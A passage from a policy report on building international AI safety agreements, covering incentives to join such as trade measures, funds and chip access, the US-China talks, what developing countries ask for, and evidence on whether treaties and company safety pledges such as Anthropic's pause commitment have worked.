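Agreed testing methods would help treaty inspectors because a government could no longer dismiss a bad result by blaming a foreign laboratory's unusual test. But the network has no power to demand access to a model or to certify one as safe. The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so they didn't show whether institutes could get comparable results from a secret internal model.

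Political support has also been unsteady. The network dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025, and Kornbluh notes that the American centre has changed its name twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that national institutes work together to build technical capacity for verification, and that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A joint test on a model that both countries already have would be an easy way to start, since neither would have to reveal a secret.

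## Persuading states and companies to join and stay

Inspectors can check only the countries that let them in, and a state that stays outside an agreement can free-ride on its members' precautions. Negotiators therefore have to make membership more attractive than staying out, both when a state joins and afterwards.

### Tools that change the incentives

Treaties on other hazards have used several tools:

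- A minimum-participation clause delays everyone's duties until enough states, or certain named states, have ratified.
- Trade measures restrict what members may buy from outsiders or sell to them.
- A fund pays poorer members for the extra cost of complying.
- Shared technology gives members the means to comply.
- A club gives some benefit, such as early warnings or cheaper trade, only to its members.

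A minimum-participation clause and trade measures work well together. Suppose 20 countries are considering a treaty, and each would lose 6 units by joining, after counting the benefit it gets from its own precautions. Members refuse to trade certain goods with outsiders, so each outsider loses 1 unit for every member.

If four countries have joined, a fifth would lose 4 by staying out and 6 by joining, so it stays out. If eight have joined, each member has seven partners and would lose 7 by leaving but only 6 by staying, so all eight stay. The other 12 countries are then better off joining too. Negotiators could therefore have the treaty take effect when the eighth country ratifies. The first seven would risk nothing by ratifying, because they would have no duties until then.

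If a treaty names countries that must ratify it before it takes effect, each of them has a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, and 30 years later nine of those ratifications are still missing. The Kyoto Protocol had to be ratified by industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused, the others couldn't reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed terms for it to join the World Trade Organization.

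### How the Montreal Protocol combined them

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989, after ratification by at least 11 parties that together used two-thirds of the world's supply of the controlled chemicals.

From 1990 members of the Montreal Protocol couldn't import CFCs from countries outside it, and from 1993 they couldn't export CFCs to them. In 1993 they also stopped importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from those countries. A country that stayed out therefore lost customers as well as suppliers. But it could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits, so refusing to sign didn't by itself bring a penalty.

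Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still refused to join, because substitutes were expensive and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund with $160 million for its first three years, plus up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

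The fund pays only the extra cost of complying. If a factory needs $1.2 million to switch to a substitute but would have spent $500,000 on new machines anyway, the fund covers the remaining $700,000. Seven developing countries and seven others sit on the committee that runs it, and a decision needs a majority in each group. Donors agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

Nobody can say how much each tool contributed, because substitutes were becoming cheaper at the same time and the parties rarely had to use the trade measures. But China and India had asked for money before they joined, which is fairly strong evidence that the fund mattered to them.

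### Chips, models, testing and markets

| Tool | In the Montreal Protocol | Possible AI equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum participation | 11 parties with two-thirds of consumption | Training limits begin when the United States and China have both ratified | Either can block the limits |
| Trade measures | No trade in CFCs with outsiders | Members buy AI services only from developers that pass agreed tests, and sell advanced chips only to other members | Anyone can download a published model |
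| Fund | $240 million for the first three years | Grants for testing centres and incident response teams | Donors have to keep paying |
| Shared technology | Equipment and licences for substitutes | Testing tools, and early access to models for defenders | More access means more places from which a thief could steal |
| Extra time | Ten years for developing countries | Later deadlines for states without frontier developers | A developer could move there |

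Access to advanced chips looks like the strongest reward, because few companies can make them. But it might not persuade China. The H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip industry. A government that expects Washington to cut off its supply has little reason to accept limits in exchange for more chips. Countries without a chip industry would value the offer more.

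Countries can put pressure on companies directly by setting conditions for market entry. President Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can enter markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The threat of exclusion has to be credible, though. Members of the Montreal Protocol could buy CFCs from one another, but ten small countries that excluded the leading American models might hurt their own businesses more than the developers. The European Union's threat is more credible because its market is so large.

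Companies could also gain from a common market entry rule. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments recognise each other's safety assessments when their requirements and methods are equivalent. If ten countries each required a separate test costing $5 million, a developer would pay $50 million to sell in all of them. With mutual recognition it would pay $5 million, so it would have a reason to lobby its own government to join.

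### Starting small or starting universal

A small group can agree faster because it has fewer governments to satisfy, and it can make stricter promises. It can also grow, as the Montreal Protocol did from 24 signatories to 198 parties. For AI, a small group might be enough for some purposes. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement between those two on large training runs would cover about 90% of that computing power, and one among all other countries would cover about 10%.

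But a small group may come to look like a cartel. Seven countries that exported nuclear technology began meeting in 1975 to agree on limits to their exports. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, but it admits new ones only by consensus, and India has been trying to join since 2016.

A universal agreement leaves careless developers and terrorists fewer places to go, and gives the countries most exposed to other people's mistakes a say in the rules. But if decisions need consensus, as in the climate talks, any determined government can delay it.

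How many countries an agreement needs at the start depends on who can cause the harm. Two countries could start an agreement to limit the largest training runs, as long as others could join later on published terms. Rules on DNA orders or AI-assisted cyberattacks need many countries from the start, because an attacker could use any country that lacks them.

### The United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described talks planned for September as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration. Asia Times reported that the agenda was due to include the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection. Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing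 the AI race.

Both governments published the results of Xi's state visit to Washington that month. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet contains the same two promises. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs but says analysts valued the new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating.

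The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differ more. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. China's official account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), does not mention military decisions.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
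|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed in September to call it "super intelligence" | China still calls it "AI" |
| September dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control, in Shenzhen | Humans must take part in military decisions | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
| Regulation, in Shenzhen | Trump warned that it could hamper innovation | Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI's security risks |

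Trump's warning comes from Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent's own wording also varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A drone that chose its own target during a small raid would violate the first version but might not violate the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese account also omits the incident channel and the AI dialogue planned for November.

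The two governments have therefore promised to talk, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on its frontier developers. Their rivalry continued during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including on data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

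A realistic next step would be for both governments to publish the same text on military decisions. Neither would have to give up any chips or models, and their partners would learn whether an agreement exists.

### Two rival clubs

China has also been building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include China, Russia and Brazil, and most belong to the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries usually have to ratify an agreement after signing it, so the final membership could differ.

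China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The body will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and try to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", but the article reports no limits on frontier models and no inspections. China's Foreign Ministry emphasises sharing AI's benefits. At the Shanghai AI conference that followed, Chinese planners released an action plan for co-operation on computing power, open technology and security. A Chinese government research academy has also invited organisations worldwide to pool their resources for testing models. China is offering developing countries much of what they ask for without having to restrict its own companies.

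The American club is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and rare minerals. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement that favours AI-driven growth. Members can get benefits such as faster chip shipments, through a system the United States plans to test in Panama's ports.

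Neither club makes its benefits depend on safety, though either could do so without a new treaty. For example, Pax Silica could reserve its fastest shipping for data centres that report incidents, and the Shanghai organisation could lend computing power only to projects that pass a safety test. But the clubs could also compete for members by asking less of them. The European Union warned against this kind of race to the bottom at the UN meeting in Geneva in July.

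### Why middle powers sign

The declarations that the United States and China haven't signed are attracting other governments. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Call for Control that Finland and Norway launched, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That is half of the 64 states that might be enough for a norm to begin spreading by itself. The Paris Call, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration, had the support of 17 states and ten developers. Three days later, Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI company leaders.

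Most of these governments have little to lose by signing, because few have a frontier developer that the rules would slow down. But an accident in California or Beijing could reach all of them. Signing also lets a government show voters that it is doing something, and gives it a place in later negotiations. Acting together gives middle powers more influence than any has alone.

Some governments are keeping their options open. Germany and the Netherlands both belong to Pax Silica, but Germany also signed the Call for Control and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call. The Netherlands also has leverage, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If governments with such leverage made sales depend on safety rules, they could change other countries' incentives in a way that a declaration doesn't. But they would risk American retaliation and lose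 export income, so a signature is weak evidence that they would do it.

### What developing countries ask for

More than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before.

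The UN had collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN office for digital technologies (ODET), the co-chairs found agreement that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI, and that closing them will take sustained investment.

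The requests fall under three headings.

**Computing power.** Participants at November's summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, funded by governments, companies and charities. A pool of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, before buildings and electricity. In 90 days it could do about 3.9 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Researchers could use it to test models and adapt them to local languages, but not to build models that rival the frontier ones. Sharing chips on this scale therefore adds little to the risk of losing control of AI.

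**Expertise.** High-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by Global Issues. Warnings are of little use to a government that has nobody to act on them. Countries also want to test models in their own languages, because the UN's scientific panel found that models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

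One way to persuade states to join is to give them a vote. In the Montreal Protocol's fund, for example, developing countries can block a decision. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as giving every government an equal seat. That seat is worth less than a vote because the Dialogue produces only a summary by its co-chairs, and the General Assembly has so far provided for just one more session.

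In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, suggest a trust fund like the IPCC's to pay for poorer countries to attend. They also want a common safety baseline built from existing texts, and trials in which a few countries supervise the same AI products together. These steps would cost little, but countries that can afford to attend may still have no influence on what is agreed.

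### The Bridgetown summit and the one-year call

The UN and Barbados held their summit on AI safety on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and did not plan to negotiate an agreement. Military AI was not on the agenda. At the close, Guterres asked states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua reported that he wanted the framework within a year.

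His framework would include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- standards, safeguards and basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support so that every country can apply them.

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework is "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. This makes the framework easier to join, but it doesn't change the incentives of a country that would rather do nothing. Guterres has also proposed a global fund for capacity-building, which could change those incentives if donors agreed to pay by a formula, as they do under the Montreal Protocol. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to continue work on both proposals.

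Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that it should be a condition of the sale. She also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. A switch would protect a small country from a faulty service it had bought, but it wouldn't stop an agent attacking from abroad, and using it could disable hospitals or banks that depend on the model. Liability would also cover attacks from abroad, if Barbados could enforce a judgment against a foreign company.

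### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

Many developing countries worry that safety rules will keep the leading countries and companies ahead. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty set a precedent by allowing five states to keep nuclear weapons while the other parties promised never to acquire them. In return, the five promised to help the others with nuclear energy and to negotiate disarmament. India never joined, calling the treaty discriminatory, and many members complain that the five haven't disarmed.

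The usual argument for international AI rules is that an unsafe system harms everyone, including people in countries that had no part in building it. Poor countries may be hurt most, since they have the fewest people to respond. This is a good reason to have rules, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them or write them. A rule can also reduce a real danger while protecting the companies already ahead.

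A rule's design determines how much it favours the leaders. A cap on training compute would let a country that already has powerful models keep them while stopping others from catching up. Testing requirements also burden small developers more if everyone must meet them. A $20 million test adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but doubles the cost of a $20 million one. Requiring tests only for the most capable models avoids this problem. A duty to report accidents mostly burdens the developers whose models cause them.

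Restrictions on published models are the hardest case. Developing countries rely on these models because they are cheap and adaptable, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. An agreement that restricts publication should also give developing countries affordable access to comparable models. Otherwise they would have good reason to join any group that still allowed publication.

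### Companies as parties

States make treaties, but companies own the models the rules cover. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7 had lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI firms. In July a new commission under the ITU brought heads of state together with executives from companies including Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

Some companies now support stricter rules than governments impose. In December, Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also wants graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research on their own, and a "safety brake" outside the model that can pause or shut down a dangerous system. Under its proposals, cloud companies would have to check who rents large amounts of computing power. By comparison, an American executive order of June 2026 lets developers choose whether to give the government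 access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and rules out mandatory licences.

A company may want binding rules because it fears losing customers if it restrains itself voluntarily. In 1986 DuPont, then the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits. It expected regulation in the United States and didn't want foreign competitors to escape it. AI companies that ask for rules may have a similar motive, but the rules can still be good.

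Companies have been less willing to give up control or accept liability. Companies in the OECD's survey were less supportive than other respondents of notifying a public body when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Microsoft's executive summary covers testing, customer checks and emergency planning, but not compensation for victims. Microsoft also wants governments to use the industry's expertise "from the start" when implementing the rules, though governments would keep authority over requirements and major decisions.

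Governments need that expertise because few officials have built a frontier model. But a company might recommend tests that its own models pass, or customer checks that only large cloud providers can afford. Industry experts on the Montreal Protocol's technical panels helped show which substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals worked, but only governments voted. An AI agreement could also give votes only to governments, publish every company's advice, and pay independent experts to check it.

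Companies can also face conflicting demands from governments. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. An American developer that promised other countries to refuse certain military uses could therefore lose government contracts at home, so states should make such promises themselves.

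### Public opinion

Public worry about AI gives politicians some reason to act, but it varies by country. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, which didn't include China, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 16% were more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

Respondents also disagreed that a leading power should be in charge. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. An agreement in which other countries have real votes may therefore be easier to defend at home than one that the United States and China write alone. But people can worry about AI without basing their vote on it, and the survey didn't ask what they would give up for safety.

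### A package for a cautious state

A middle-income country might have no frontier developer and a growing data-centre industry. Its government might doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and suspect that the rules will mostly help richer countries. Negotiators could offer the country the following terms. The yearly costs and benefits are invented.

| What it gives | Cost | What it gets | Value |
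|---|---|---|---|
| A testing centre that shares its results | $15 million | A share of a regional pool of chips | $8 million |
| Checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | $4 million | Help from other members' testers | $3 million |
| Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million | Early warnings and emergency help | $5 million |
| | | A grant for half of its costs | $10 million |
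| **Total** | **$20 million** | **Total** | **$26 million** |

The value of warnings and emergency help assumes a yearly chance of 1 in 50 that an AI-assisted attack costs the country $500 million, and that membership halves the expected loss:

0.02 × $500 million × 0.5 = $5 million

The country would hear some warnings even as an outsider. If those are worth $2 million, then

gain from joining = 26 − 20 − 2 = $4 million a year

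The government would also get one vote in a body whose decisions require a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other members. The treaty would take effect only after 30 states had ratified it, including at least one with a frontier developer, so the country wouldn't have to pay for an arrangement that never started.

It could get out in several ways:

- If the grant or the chips are more than six months late, it may suspend the duties they were meant to support. The Montreal Protocol has a similar rule, under which a developing country can report that it can't comply because the promised help hasn't arrived.
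- After two years, it may leave for any reason with a year's notice.
- If membership falls below 30, or the last member with a frontier developer leaves, it may leave with four months' notice.

When a member leaves, it loses its vote, its grant and its share of the chips, but it must still protect other members' secrets and report any incident that happened while it was a member.

If the chips never arrive, the gain of $4 million becomes a loss of $4 million, and a sensible government would leave. Donors should therefore have the pool running before the costly duties begin. They should also keep supplying it every year, because a country that received all its benefits at the start would have little reason to stay.

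## Judging whether an agreement has worked

A country may stay in an agreement for decades because it receives chips, grants and warnings, even if the agreement has made nobody safer. A review therefore has to answer four separate questions:

1. Did the right parties sign?
2. Did they do what they had promised?
3. Did they behave differently because of the promise?
4. Did the risk fall?

Whether states comply with an agreement reveals little about whether it changed their behaviour. Suppose several countries already plan to cut a pollutant by 10%. If a treaty requires 5%, they all comply and the treaty changes nothing. If it requires 40% and they manage 25%, they all break it, yet they cut 15 percentage points more than they had planned. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warned that compliance is often high because treaties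 require little more than states would have done anyway.

To judge whether an agreement has worked, reviewers have to estimate what the parties would have done without it. Scientists can do this quite well for the ozone layer because they understand its chemistry. In 2009 a NASA-led team simulated a world in which countries had kept increasing their use of CFCs, and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Nobody has a comparable model of AI development.

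### Harms that are rare or have never happened

It is hardest to tell whether risk has fallen when the harm is rare, because a long quiet period is likely whether or not the agreement works. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% without an effective agreement and 0.5% with one:

chance of five quiet years without an effective agreement = 0.99^5 ≈ 95.1%

chance of five quiet years with one = 0.995^5 ≈ 97.5%

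Someone who began with even odds that the agreement was effective should raise that estimate only to 50.6% after five quiet years. Reaching 95% would take nearly 600 quiet years.

Reviewers need to count AI near misses rather than wait for accidents. Airlines check whether their pilots fly safely in a similar way, by searching flight recorders for hard landings and steep approaches, which happen often enough to show a trend.

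Counts of reported near misses can mislead because a good agreement also improves reporting. If companies report 20 of 100 near misses before an agreement and 48 of 60 afterwards, reports more than double even though near misses fall by 40%. Reviewers can correct for this by checking a random sample of companies' records for unreported near misses.

Tests of models are another substitute. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one that uses common tricks to get round refusals. If signatories' models improved faster than other companies' models, an agreement on misuse might be partly responsible. But refusal scores are weak evidence of whether an agent given a harmless task would break into another company's network to complete it, and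 developers can train models to do well on a public test.

Drills measure safeguards more directly. Reviewers could time shutdowns and record how often hired hackers manage to steal a model's weights. They should choose the measures before the agreement starts and use several, since a developer can improve one score without making its models much safer.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

The broadest evidence on whether treaties work comes from a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and that the team analysed 53 treaties.

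The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. They then tested whether results varied with the treaty's subject and design. Their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included comparisons by field, enforcement and number of countries, so they were less free to choose comparisons because the results looked interesting.

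Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child tended to have more child labour afterwards, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less.

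The team also compared four ways of holding countries to their promises: complaints procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. A penalty makes this less attractive. They conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

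That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, for several reasons.

Some treaties address harder problems than others, so comparing their outcomes directly is a misleading way to judge which worked better. A country that opens its markets gets access to other markets in return, and its exporters will press it to keep the bargain. There is no such return for a government that promises to stop torturing prisoners.

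Countries also choose which treaties to join. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states can declare in advance which court they prefer for their disputes. *Causal inference international law and maritime disputes* points out that states probably choose with those disputes in mind, so later differences between states that did and didn't make a declaration may come from their reasons for choosing. The same problem affects the enforcement finding that treaties with penalties do better. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply or when a treaty demands large changes, and either could explain the finding.

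Researchers may also find no effect because they lack data. They usually compare countries that joined an agreement with countries that did not, but almost every country has joined the Montreal Protocol. Z-statistics depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, and governments collect far more data on trade than on torture.

The study is therefore good evidence that a treaty signed by many states does not necessarily work. It is weaker evidence that penalties would make an AI treaty work, although the prisoner's dilemma gives a separate reason to expect them to help.

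Treaties negotiated by smaller groups tended to have larger effects, perhaps because their members already agreed or because large groups weaken the text to satisfy everyone. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them at signature than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change behaviour. Governments may also sign after they have already begun to change. Either way, a review that looks only at the first year could make an agreement seem more successful than it is.

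### The White House pledges

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

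The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where 11 of them scored zero. The paper gives the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% matches the company scores it reports.

These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct, since a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Some points were also easy to get, and companies averaged 92% on watermarking partly because those that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions, when random guessing would have led them to agree on about half, so the pledges were often too vague for careful readers to judge the same way.

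The scores can't show that the commitments changed anything. Every company published its models' capabilities, but companies advertise those anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. They recommend precise commitments tailored to what each company does, and a public report after six months on what each signatory has changed.

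### Seoul, Hiroshima and the company scorecards

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. In December that year, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, six had published none, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

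Publishing a safety framework was an easy commitment to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. A more serious problem is that many commitments were too vague for the researchers to tell whether a company had kept them.

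No scores exist for the G7's Hiroshima code. The OECD (2025) analysed reports from the first companies and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test models and reduce risks, but these were the companies' own descriptions of themselves. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure. Companies also emphasised the influence of EU legislation, so the code may have contributed little to some of the practices they described. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, and the OECD has since revised the questionnaire (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*).

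The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The 2025 scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
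| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

Six of the seven companies graded in both editions improved, but the institute has changed its indicators since 2025, so small differences between editions mean little. The best grade for preparing for extreme risks was a D+. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and can't easily distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights.

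Averages can also hide an important change. Anthropic's score barely moved between the two editions, although the company had dropped its best-known promise in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't introduce the required safeguards in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to pausing regardless of what competitors do.

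Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Second, governments had acted slowly and had become more interested in economic growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

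The company also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful company's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, but its research and example take 3 points off the risk from its rivals. If pausing ended that influence, the total risk would rise by 1 point. But if the influence took only 1 point off the risk, pausing would lower the total by 1 point. Nobody has measured either effect, and a company that profits from continuing has a reason to believe that pausing would raise the risk.

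Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals and risk reports. It will grade itself on the goals and produce a report every three to six months, which outside experts will review in some circumstances. It also published a separate list of the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. By July it had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

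One of the Future of Life Institute's graders wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The graders also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own promises to pause. They warned that if each company relaxes its rules whenever a competitor does, they may all end up with weak rules. The institute wants Anthropic to restore its pledge.

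Some people doubt that the company ever promised to pause alone. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter examined an earlier explanation of if-then commitments. Under that explanation, developers would delay a model "if needed", but it was not specified whether this applied when rivals carried on. The commenter thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for that case. A promise that leaves this question open is easier to abandon, because its maker can deny having broken it.

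The original policy had some effect. Anthropic credits it with better filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons. The company introduced these filters in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required companies to publish them. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the dates are at least consistent with its account.

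Anthropic kept the part that one company could manage alone. It withdrew the promise to pause, which could have made it lose its position in the industry, before it reached the highest capability levels. One company's decision is weak evidence, but four leading developers moved in the same direction, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. A promise that rivals don't share can therefore show that a precaution is feasible and give lawmakers a text to copy, but governments shouldn't rely on it once keeping it would hurt the company.

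Companies could instead promise to pause if their rivals do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed a pause if leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. But neither has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Until somebody does, the conditions can't be met, so no company can break the promise. A minimum-participation clause in a treaty would solve the problem by naming the parties and the trigger in advance.

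### Preparing for a five-year review

The most useful work on reviewing an agreement happens before it begins. Governments should record how companies behave at the start, because reviewers can't measure change without a baseline. They should also decide what would count as failure, since after five years each party will prefer the criterion it has met. If some countries have to start later than others, negotiators could draw lots for the order. Reviewers could then compare early and late starters without the results being skewed by the most willing countries choosing to go first.

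Reviewers should be independent of the parties and able to inspect records. They should also look beyond average scores, because good marks for transparency can offset a failure to keep the most important promise.

The Seoul commitments are a good test case. A five-year review would take place in May 2029, so December 2026 is about halfway.

| What to check | Sign of failure | The Seoul commitments so far |
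|---|---|---|
| Membership | Developers that could cause the harm stay out | The leading American companies signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't |
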